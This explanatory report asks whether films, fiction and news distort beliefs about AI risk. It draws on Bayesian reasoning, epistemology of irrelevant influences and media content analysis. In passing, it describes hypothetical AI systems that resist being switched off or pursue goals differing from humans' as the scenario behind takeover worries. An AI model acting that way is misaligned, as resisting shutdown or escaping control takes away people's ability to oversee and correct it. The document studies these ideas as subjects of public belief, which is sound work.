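# Do films, fiction and news distort beliefs about artificial intelligence, and how can the claim be tested?

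## What the claim says and who makes it

When advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes up, somebody usually mentions *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film in which a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war. Some people mean that the danger is real and Hollywood noticed it early, while others mean that the worried person has mistaken fiction for reality. Both opinions appeared in September 2026, after insiders at AI companies warned publicly that their technology might kill everyone. In NPR's *Cineplexity* (2026), an American radio feature about films, three journalists responded to the warnings by discussing films about killer AI, and one of them, Scott Detrow, concluded, "friends, we saw the movie." A few days earlier, after President Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that "we've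 all seen this movie before", meaning that the media get worked up over a catastrophe that never comes, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

AI may become a transformative technology, one that changes work, wealth and power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has lived through the arrival of machines more capable than people, so opinions about it have to start from something other than experience. That starting point is called a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a particular body of evidence. For example, someone who has read none of the arguments might put the chance that AI escapes human control this century at 2%, or at 40%. The claim is that films, novels and headlines distort such priors. A prior is distorted when it has shifted because of a source whose content does not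 depend enough on the truth to justify the shift.

Researchers have several ideas about how stories could shift beliefs about AI. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The cryptographer Matthew Green once complained that half of the AI safety community seemed to be "people who saw Terminator too many times", and Drezner used the heuristic to answer him in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. Drezner pointed out that history has very few cases of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and laypeople alike turn to fictional ones. His evidence included a *Financial Times* essay by Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on AI, which used *Jurassic Park* to warn about the race to build superhuman systems. The essay shows how Hogarth explained a belief, but it doesn't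 establish how he came to hold it.

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects and encourages one interpretation. An editor who puts a picture of a red-eyed robot above an accurate story about medical software has framed the software as a menace. Cultivation happens over years, as the media repeat a pattern that gradually shapes what people believe about the world. If films affect beliefs about AI through cultivation, a single film might have no detectable effect even if a lifetime of films had a large one.

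### Three claims in one

"Films distort beliefs about AI" combines three claims. The content claim is that the media contain a skewed picture of the technology. The effect claim is that exposure to this picture changes what people believe. The accuracy claim is that exposure leaves people's beliefs less accurate than they would have been without it. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, counting killer robots in films doesn't show whether audiences believe in them. But people who have evidence for one claim tend to assume the other two.

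Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the company that supplies most of the chips AI depends on, has made all three kinds of claim. In a podcast interview covered by TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, he complained that "90% of the messaging" was pessimism and talk of the end of the world. Someone could check this content claim against a sample of articles. He added that the messaging was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. To test this effect claim, someone would have to compare people who had heard the messages with similar people who had not. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. This is a claim about accuracy, and it is by far the hardest of the three to check.

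The usual standard for judging probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them happen. But measuring calibration takes many predictions, and the world can end at most once. If humanity survives to 2031, Huang's prediction will have come true, but someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would also have expected that outcome.

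In at least one real case, the content and effect claims look true and the accuracy claim looks false. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager accidentally hacks into a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command and nearly starts a world war, because the machine cannot tell a game from the real thing. Few people would call this a balanced picture of military computing. Ronald Reagan watched the film in the week of its release and asked military leaders how realistic it was. According to WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), they decided that it was not far-fetched at all, and early security measures for government computers followed. The film led Reagan to ask a good question, and the White House ended up better informed, but most viewers cannot check a film's plot with the military.

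A made-up example shows that the same thing can happen when nobody checks anything. Suppose the best available evidence supports a 10% probability for some kind of accident, and a viewer who has never thought about it starts at 1%. A lurid film moves the viewer to 8%. The film's picture was skewed and the viewer moved for a bad reason, but the error shrank from nine percentage points to two. If the film had moved the viewer to 30%, the error would have grown to twenty points. An experimenter who measured only the movement would record "film increases fear" in both cases. To tell whether the belief became more accurate, the experimenter would need an independent estimate of the probability, and for AI that estimate is what people are arguing about. The viewer who ended at 8% also got closer by luck, which is a poor reason to trust a source. This is roughly why the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky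 objects to treating fiction as evidence at all.

### Four directions of alleged distortion

The most familiar complaint is that the media cause too much fear of an AI takeover. Green's joke is one example. Another is Huang's remark, quoted by Landymore in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "science fiction narrative". People in and around the technology industry have long had this worry. The think tank ITIF (2016) warned that myths about AI could inspire fears that hold back progress. Critics of the industry make the complaint too. Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?*, an essay from the American left, accepts that AI does serious harm but still finds the fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) suspect, because its force "depends entirely on what we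 picture". According to the essay, people picture HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Skynet, and the machines of *The Matrix*, all of them cunning and ruthless.

News coverage can also be blamed for distorting beliefs about AI, even when films play no part. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter about making AI safe. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* described the letter as remarkably even-handed and accused CNET and the BBC of turning it into alarming headlines.

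The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio does not easily fit the claim that fear of AI comes from films. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, he told BBC News' *Why Terminator* that the series did not fit how researchers build AI systems, and that superintelligent machines were "very far" off. Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI that "that's not going to happen". Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* notes that Bengio has since come to think AI could end humanity. He disliked the films before he became worried, so they are not an obvious explanation for his worry, though a film may still influence someone who dislikes it. His change of mind also complicates the accuracy claim, because an investigator who used the expert opinion of 2019 as the standard for a sensible belief would have judged his later view distorted.

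The Future of Life Institute has the opposite complaint, that films make it harder to take the danger seriously. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, told Scientific American in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The institute says in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that such articles neatly summarise the scenario that AI researchers do not worry about, in which machines become conscious, turn evil and attack with robot bodies. The institute worries instead about a system that is very good at reaching its goals when those goals differ from ours. Such a system would need only an internet connection, not a robot body.

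This can easily lead to too little concern, because a reader who finds the robot army absurd may dismiss the argument along with it. Trump's posts seem to be an example. He promised to expose the hoax that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". It is unclear whether he got the image from a film, but the institute had been trying for years to stop newspapers from presenting the danger this way.

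People who think the danger is exaggerated object to the same pictures. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, asked the press to stop illustrating AI stories with Terminators, a request that The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* refused. LeCun worried that the pictures frighten people, while the institute worries that they make the fear look foolish. Both could be right about different readers, and an average over the whole audience might then show no effect. Not everyone who takes the risk seriously objects to the film. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* defends Skynet, though not the killer androids, as a decent introduction to the problem.

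Critics of hype say that the media make people expect too much of AI. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) examined how different channels present language models, the systems behind chatbots, and their uses in health. It warns that people who rely mainly on TikTok and Reddit may see less about the risks and become over-optimistic. The study describes what the channels carry, so it supports the content claim, but the effect on users is a reasonable guess. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026) goes further and treats the takeover story as a kind of hype. The article argues that fear of takeover is "far too friendly to AI" because it credits the machines with intelligence they do not have. People who accuse others of distorted expectations can have them too, and this article's own account of what AI can do was badly out of date when it appeared.

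AI researchers, as well as journalists and film directors, can be over-enthusiastic about AI. The Future of Life Institute's list of myths cites the proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer workshop. They expected that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

The remaining complaint is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from other harms. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark, thought most of the signatories were sincere but the statement was harmful. He argued that money and attention are finite, and that a public preoccupied with extinction will ask less about biased software, surveillance and lost jobs.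 He also suspected a commercial benefit: "Doomsaying is great marketing." Unlike the other complaints, this one could be right even if people judged the chance of every harm correctly, because they could still focus on the wrong one. A test therefore has to measure priorities as well as beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the question contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas obscure documented harms, and an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among individual readers.

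These accusations are easy to make partly because present facts settle little of the dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast and find the points where opposing arguments diverge. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human control), about 40% of the root disagreements concerned what causes what and another 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned current facts, and 11% concerned values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how gradually it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Nobody can look up the answer to either question, which makes it tempting to attribute an opponent's views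 to the films he has seen. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about where speakers got their premises, and one podcast's guests are an unusual sample of experts.

### What depends on the answer

The accusation is now part of a debate in Washington over AI law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*. Trump rejects new guardrails. Some of the support for the ban rests on a mistake if films have inflated the fear of takeover, and the same is true of support for doing nothing if films have made the danger look silly. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk already constrain what governments decide, and it examines the manifestos of rival camps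 to find the assumptions behind those narratives. Officials who could tell which expectations were well founded would at least know which narrative to discount.

A related difficulty is that politicians and journalists use surveys to support their arguments. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, Sanders cited polls on AI data centres while calling for regulation, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* contrasted Trump's "hoax" posts with an August survey in which 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities. That opposition is weak evidence about fear of an AI takeover, since people can object to a data centre over its noise or its use of water and power.

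Even a survey that asked directly about extinction could be used in two ways. It could show what voters want, which carries some weight in a democracy wherever they got their ideas. It could also be used as evidence of how dangerous AI is, but only to the extent that the answers depend on the truth. If a million respondents have all seen the same film, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to a million independent ones.

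Investigators have to define when an outside influence makes a belief unreliable, and then measure what films and news contain. They can then compare audiences, run randomised experiments, and study cases such as film releases, older technologies and other countries to test whether the content changes what experts and the public believe. They should test the claim about accuracy last, because that requires examining the reasons behind particular beliefs and checking predictions against what happened.

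## When an outside influence makes a belief unreliable

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and the rule in its odds form is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds during 90% of fires and on 1% of evenings without a fire. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the sound is strong evidence of a fire. If burnt toast also sets off the alarm, so that it sounds on 90% of evenings without a fire, the ratio is 1 and the sound should not change anyone's mind about whether there is a fire.

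The existence of a film about a machine revolt is evidence that machines might revolt only to the extent that people would have been less likely to make the film if machines posed no such danger. There may be a weak connection, since a real danger might worry engineers, who might talk to a novelist, whose book a studio might buy. But writers liked the plot long before there were computers. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", the robots kill almost everyone. Revolts make good plots whether or not real machines are dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

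It matters a great deal how close each story's likelihood ratio is to 1. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI escapes human control this century at 1%, then sees ten films about machine revolt. If she treats each film as twice as likely to exist in a world with dangerous machines as in one without them, a likelihood ratio of 2, her odds double ten times, from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and she ends at about 91%. With a ratio of 1.05, her odds grow by a factor of about 1.6, and she ends at about 1.6%. With a ratio of 1, she stays at 1%. People don't consciously do this arithmetic when they watch films, but if films alone took her from 1% to 91%, she has reacted as though the ratio were 2 for each film, and she would struggle to defend that assumption.

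The multiplication also assumes that each story adds new evidence. Suppose one novelist thought hard about computers and wrote a book that deserves a ratio of 2, and nine studios then copied the plot because the book sold well. Given the book's success, they would have copied it whether or not machines are dangerous, so each copy has a ratio of 1. The ten stories together have a ratio of 2, and the woman should end at about 2%, not 91%. Even if each studio added a little judgement of its own, worth a ratio of 1.05, she should end at only about 3%. The same arithmetic applies to ten newspapers that print the same press release.

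News differs from film because journalists mostly report things that happened. An article about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice is strong evidence that it did, but much weaker evidence of how often chatbots do this, since editors rarely print articles about chatbots that gave good advice. A reader who treats ten such articles as a fair sample of all chatbot conversations is careless in much the same way as the filmgoer, even if every article is accurate.

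### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on fiction

Yudkowsky used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk and explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. It means drawing conclusions about the world from events invented for a story. He argued that people treat films such as *The Terminator* as historical precedents, even though they don't believe the events happened. He pointed out that nobody who had watched the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when the machines were due to attack. Yet when people hear of a plan to build a very smart AI, he wrote, they ask whether the same thing didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were asking about a real war on Alpha Centauri.

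Yudkowsky's argument begins with the fact that stories don't use probability distributions. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20%, and admit to having no idea about the rest, but a novelist has to choose what happens. Yudkowsky showed how unreadable fiction would be otherwise with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45% probability. Even a novelist with excellent judgement therefore has to leave out the most useful part of a forecast, the chances of everything that does not happen in the plot.

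Yudkowsky then considered how many bits of evidence it takes to single out one scenario from all the possible ones, where each bit doubles the odds. He treated the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, one so specific that its starting odds are about 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Ten more bits would take it above 99%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step. Ten revolt films would supply ten bits if each had a likelihood ratio of 2, but less than one bit in total if each had a ratio of 1.05.

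The figure of 100 bits is an illustration, and the right figure depends on how detailed the belief is. Many separate things would have to happen for people to end up in capsules, so that outcome starts with a probability near zero. The claim that AI will escape human control can reasonably start at 1%, because it covers the capsules, the robot armies and many outcomes that nobody has filmed. This part of Yudkowsky's argument therefore works well against someone who expects the plot of a film, but much less well against someone who mentions a film as shorthand for the general worry.

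He also argued that films set the terms of debate. Journalists would ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and he compared this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Both questions hide the other options, which can mislead people even if they hold no false beliefs. When a conversation starts from *The Matrix*, people talk about armies and who would win, and don't get round to asking how many different kinds of mind engineers could build, or how much depends on how the first ones are set up.

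Yudkowsky's guess about the size of the effect has weaker support. He wrote that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates, and asked how much havoc a two-hour film must cause. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many of the priming experiments of that period. His essay explains why people shouldn't let films change their beliefs much, but it can't show how much films actually change them.

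In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a distortion he called good-story bias. He suggested that if television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people would overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because those feel familiar. His example was a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Studios don't make that film because it would be no fun to watch, but the scenario may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off an invasion of robot warriors.

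Correcting for good-story bias does not necessarily make people less afraid. Bostrom recommended giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones, and he thought the total risk might go up as a result. For example, someone who gives 6% to a robot war and 1% to a quiet extinction might revise these to 2% and 7%, which raises the total from 7% to 9%. But a future in which AI is a useful, slightly dull technology is also boring, so it deserves more credence by the same rule. The bias is therefore a reason to distrust vivid scenarios, including vivid utopias, but it does not establish whether the public is too worried overall. Bostrom offered the idea as a supposition. He called the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous and warned that findings about personal risks might not apply to the end of the world.

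### From origin to error

Showing that someone's belief about AI came from a film does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call judging a belief merely by its origin the genetic fallacy. The usual counterexample is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* notes that the dream is evidence neither for nor against the ring. In Bayesian terms, it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, regardless of where Kekulé got the idea.

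The origin of a belief is often a clue to whether it is reliable. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry compared two cases. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, and the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against bans elsewhere. The argument was worthless because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. At a séance with a Ouija board, people rest their hands on a glass, and it spells out words although nobody seems to be pushing it. Psychologists explain this by tiny muscle movements that the participants don't notice. The explanation doesn't strictly prove that there are no spirits, but it removes the participants' only reason for believing in them, which was the moving glass. Boudry concluded that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only when the belief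 has a rock-solid independent justification.

Beliefs about the future of AI mostly fall between the smoking ban and the Ouija board. There are serious arguments on several sides, but none has evidence as strong as that linking smoking to cancer, so the origins of these beliefs matter somewhat. Yudkowsky came to a similar view in *The Genetic Fallacy* and added a warning sign. If someone learns that a source is untrustworthy, reconsiders every idea that came from it, and decides they were all right anyway, the reconsidering was probably not sincere. A man who says he has put *The Terminator* out of his mind, but still expects a single machine to wake up and start a war, should probably reconsider that belief again. Yudkowsky also warned against simply reversing a bad source, so a film's silliness is no reason to believe the opposite of its plot.

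The objection "you just believe that because..." has its own literature. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a harmless case. White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. Finding the cause of a belief therefore does not by itself count against it. The question is what makes some causes worse than others.

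Philosophers usually discuss this with the example of G. A. Cohen, who chose in 1961 to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. (An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, whereas the truth of a synthetic statement depends on how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he apparently accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

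White thought that Cohen's discovery was troubling only because it revealed disagreement. Intelligent people who knew the same arguments had reached the opposite view, which is troubling whether or not anyone knows why. If White is right, pointing out that someone got a belief from *The Terminator* adds little to pointing out that other well-informed people disagree.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argued that disagreement can't be the full explanation, because an influence can mislead everyone at once. If a dictator has brainwashed a whole country, the citizens' beliefs are unreliable even though they all agree. This objection is especially relevant to films because whole generations have seen the same few stories about AI, so agreement among viewers would not be reassuring.

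Vavova defined an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. She did not assume that every such influence is harmful. Nearly everything people believe owes something to where they grew up, and if that were enough to discredit a belief, almost all beliefs would be discredited. To separate harmful influences from harmless ones, she imagined an experiment in which participants watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a dog. The experimenters later write to tell her that half of the participants saw a video with hidden images that made them misread the data, but they won't say which half she was in.

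The participant can't reasonably argue that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have seen the clean video, because she is assuming the thing in doubt. The experimenter has little reason to worry. Somebody may have shown him hidden images too, but he has no evidence of it, whereas the participant has evidence that puts her chance of having seen them at 50%.

Vavova drew from this the Good Independent Reason Principle, according to which people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. Being mistaken includes being overconfident or unreliable as well as being wrong. The principle doesn't specify how far to revise, because that depends on the strength and direction of the influence.

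Vavova's principle puts the burden of proof on the critic, because it applies only when there is evidence of a particular error. A more demanding rule would tell people to revise a belief whenever they lack independent reason to think they are reliable. White objected that such a rule leads to general scepticism, since nobody can check all of their beliefs at once without relying on some of them, and Vavova agreed that it is too demanding. A belief that came from a film often meets her condition, because studios are known to choose plots for suspense, a villain and an ending, none of which depends on what real AI will do. A viewer can know this without having any opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

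Another response to the worry is that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Schoenfield (2014) defended this view in *Permission to Believe* and argued that it removes some worries about the influence of schools and communities. Two people could look at the same evidence about AI, put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and 20%, and both be rational. But Vavova replied that people can still break their own rules. Most viewers would agree that a fictional war is not evidence about real wars. If one of them notices that a fictional war has moved her estimate from 2% to 20%, she has failed by her own standard, even if the evidence allows either estimate.

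### Hanson's condition

The economist Robin Hanson came to the problem from the mathematics of belief. Bayes' rule governs how people should move from a prior once they receive evidence, but it is silent on where the prior should come from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, proposed a constraint. He imagined that each person *i* has, besides an ordinary prior *p<sub>i</sub>*, a "pre-prior" *q<sub>i</sub>*. The pre-prior contains the probabilities the person would give before knowing which priors nature and upbringing would hand out to everyone. For any event *E*, and for priors *p<sub>1</sub>* to *p<sub>N</sub>* belonging to *N* people, he required that:

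*q<sub>i</sub>*(*E* | *p<sub>1</sub>*, *p<sub>2</sub>*, ..., *p<sub>N</sub>*) = *p<sub>i</sub>*(*E*)

The left side is the probability that the person would give the event from an outside view, after learning who ended up with which prior. The right side is the probability the person actually starts with. Hanson called a person pre-rational if the two match. In other words, people should treat having a certain prior as one more piece of information, and keep the prior only if that information supports it.

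*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives the example of a drunk programmer who builds an AI and sets its optimism somewhere between −100, which makes it constantly expect disaster, and +100, which makes it expect heaven. An AI that learned this would have no grounds for trusting its own optimism or pessimism.

An example with twins shows how the pre-rationality condition applies to films. Their father tosses a coin to decide which of them sees *The Terminator* and which sees a comedy about a helpful robot. Anna sees *The Terminator* and grows up with a prior probability of 20% for an AI catastrophe. Ben sees the comedy and grows up with a prior of 2%. Both know about the coin. Looking at the situation from outside, Anna would say that the coin toss has no connection with the dangers of AI, so the chance of catastrophe must be the same whichever prior she received. But pre-rationality requires that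 chance to be 20% if she received the first prior and 2% if she received the second. She must either claim that the toss was somehow connected with the dangers of AI or stop letting it decide what she believes.

The condition applies equally to Ben, although he never saw a frightening film and may feel that he has nothing to correct. If both twins' pre-priors put the chance at 5%, Anna should lower her estimate to 5% and Ben should raise his. People arguing about AI can easily miss this because they tend to assume that someone unaffected by films would believe that nothing will go wrong.

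Anna could object that the film taught her something. Hanson's model allows for this, since it treats differences in information separately from differences in priors. But if the film counts as information, Anna should update on its likelihood ratio, which is close to 1. The film therefore doesn't justify an 18-point gap between the twins, whether we treat it as information or as an influence on Anna's prior.

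Hanson's own examples were about genes and upbringing. If optimism is partly genetic, a woman who is more optimistic than her sister can't think that her genes gave her better information about the world than her sister's did. He said the same about children who copy their beliefs from the adults around them, unless there is some reason to think certain children are better at picking the true ones. He concluded that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

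This demands more than Vavova's principle, which lets people keep a belief until they have reason to suspect an error. Hanson wants them to have some basis for thinking that their own prior came from a better process than other people's did. An obvious reply is that the pre-prior must have come from somewhere too, and its origins may be no better. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration. The argument has not had much scrutiny, and in Overcoming Bias' *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson reported that the paper had gathered 17 citations in twelve years. For films, the dispute makes little practical difference. People know that studios choose plots for reasons unrelated to the truth, so on either view, a viewer who has only the film to go on should discount its effect.

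### What fiction can legitimately do

People can still learn from fiction, because a film can bring a hypothesis to mind even if it supplies no evidence for it. When Reagan asked about *WarGames*, his military advisers supplied the evidence. If their answer raised his estimate of the danger, the increase was justified, even though the film itself had a likelihood ratio of about 1. A viewer without advisers might also reasonably become more worried by reconsidering facts she already knew.

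A hypothesis from a film still needs evidence from elsewhere. Films also present some hypotheses far more often than others, so someone could carefully investigate every danger shown in films, judge each one well, and still never think of dangers that wouldn't make an entertaining film. Yudkowsky thought this was the worst effect. He believed that relying on other people's imaginations stops people from using their own.

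Fiction can also contain an argument. If a character in a novel explains why a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, readers can check the reasoning, and it is no weaker because the character is fictional. Boudry made the same point about mathematics. Someone may have been drunk, or taught by a Nazi, when he learned that there is no largest prime number, but that makes no difference once he has the proof in front of him. The plot, however, adds no support to the argument, because if the machine in the novel then resists, it does so only because the author wrote it that way.

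Some authors also know a lot about the subject. Vernor Vinge, who wrote *Marooned in Realtime*, was a mathematician and computer scientist as well as a novelist. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, the novel's most technologically advanced character, who didn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised he was arguing about the medical condition of a fictional character. He decided he could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç that way, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast. That choice deserves some weight because Vinge knew the field.

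Vinge's novel deserves about as much weight as his opinion would, reduced to allow for whatever he wrote to suit the story. A likelihood ratio of 1.05 may be too low for a novel by an expert who was trying to be realistic, and a reader who learns that the book was written this way has reason to take it more seriously. Silva (2016) argued more generally that learning where a belief came from can strengthen it, for instance when the fact itself caused the belief. Still, it is usually better to read what such an author says outside the novel, where he can say "probably" and "I don't know". How well science fiction writers have done as forecasters is a separate question, which their record can help answer.

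### When "you got that from a film" should count

The remark lowers justified confidence only if the film actually moved the belief. It isn't enough that the belief resembles the plot. People are often too quick to assume this kind of influence in their opponents. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observed that we often reject what other people report by attributing biases to them, and examined how often doing so helps to preserve rational belief. Vavova wrote her independence rule for people examining their own beliefs, but it is a good rule for critics too. A critic can't argue that an AI takeover is absurd, so anyone who expects one must have got the idea from Hollywood, so the expectation can be dismissed. That assumes the conclusion, as the woman with the dog did.

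Another condition is that the film would have been much the same if the belief were false. Most films about robot uprisings meet it. A novel by a careful expert meets it less well, and a documentary that accurately shows a real accident hardly meets it at all.

The remaining question is whether the person has other support for the belief that doesn't depend on the film. Someone may have read ten articles since seeing it, but only because the film made her look for articles that agreed with it. Finding out what a belief is based on takes some work, but there are tests for it.

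If the film did move the belief, would have existed anyway, and is the only support, then confidence should return to where it would have been without the film, not drop to zero. A man who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, but could defend 25% with arguments he has checked, should lower his estimate by five points. The woman who went from 1% to 91% because of ten films should return to near 1%.

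The same conditions apply to people who think the danger is ridiculous. Suppose someone would have put the risk at 5%, but says 0.1% because the subject reminds him of an Arnold Schwarzenegger film. His belief also came from a film, so he should raise his estimate to 5%.

Often nobody can tell how much a film contributed to a belief. People rarely remember where they first met an idea, and a film seen at twelve may have influenced which arguments sounded plausible at thirty. Yarandi (2023) discussed "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is a cause for worry but does not justify giving up the belief. He argued that people in this position have a reason to do something that would settle the worry. A person who suspects that her fear of AI comes from *The Terminator* doesn't have to drop the fear immediately, but she has a reason to check the arguments.

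## Measuring what films and news say about AI

Researchers usually check a claim like Jensen Huang's, that 90% of the messaging about AI is pessimistic, by content analysis, which means asking the same questions about each text or film and counting the answers. They first decide what to include in the sample, for example every article in five newspapers that contains the words "artificial intelligence". Then they write a coding scheme, a list of questions with rules for answering them. "Does the machine try to kill a human character?" is a better question than "Is the machine evil?" because viewers are more likely to understand it the same way and give the same answer.

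At least two people, known as coders, answer the questions independently, and the investigator compares their answers. The plain percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose two coders look for mentions of human extinction in 100 articles, and each marks ten. If both had picked their ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 articles, nearly all of them articles that neither had marked. Many researchers therefore report a statistic called kappa, for which Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues (2019), in *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots*, give the formula:

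κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agreed on 92 of 100 articles, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by guessing.

Hand coding is slow, so large projects combine it with automatic searches. For *Contending Frames*, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET used 10,000 articles they had annotated by hand to write search queries for frames such as "Killer Robots" and "World Without Work", then ran the queries on 7.9 million articles. More recently, researchers have used language models to code articles, a practice that *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) examines for news coverage. A model can code thousands of articles in a day, but its mistakes may all be biased in the same direction, so researchers still have to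 check its results against a sample coded by hand.

Investigators also have to decide how much weight to give each item. In a year with ten films about AI, seven might feature a friendly machine and sell a million tickets each, while three feature a murderous one and sell 50 million each. The films with murderous machines would make up 30% of the total but account for about 96% of the tickets. Weighting films by ticket sales measures what audiences watch rather than what studios make. That matters more for a claim about public beliefs, although one person may buy several tickets.

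The best-known AI films reach most people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

### How dark the films are

In 2026 Andrew Maynard assembled 169 films from 31 countries in which AI is central to the plot, the earliest from 1927. He sorted them by the kind of future they show in *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, published in Future of Being Human. He found that 32% showed dystopian futures, 22% showed what he calls continuation, meaning the present plus AI, and 12% showed protopia, a future that keeps improving without becoming perfect. The share of dystopian films has fallen since 1927, and American films were the least dystopian of the five countries and regions he compared.

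Maynard concluded that most of the films are not dystopian, but this depends heavily on his coding scheme. He counted a film as dystopian if people live on in a much worse world, and put films in which machines defeat, replace or wipe out humanity in a separate category, "supersession". The second-largest category, continuation, was 22% of the films, so supersession can be at most 22%, and the two bleak categories together make up between 32% and 54%. Most people would call human extinction a dystopian ending, and by their definition the bleak films could be a majority.

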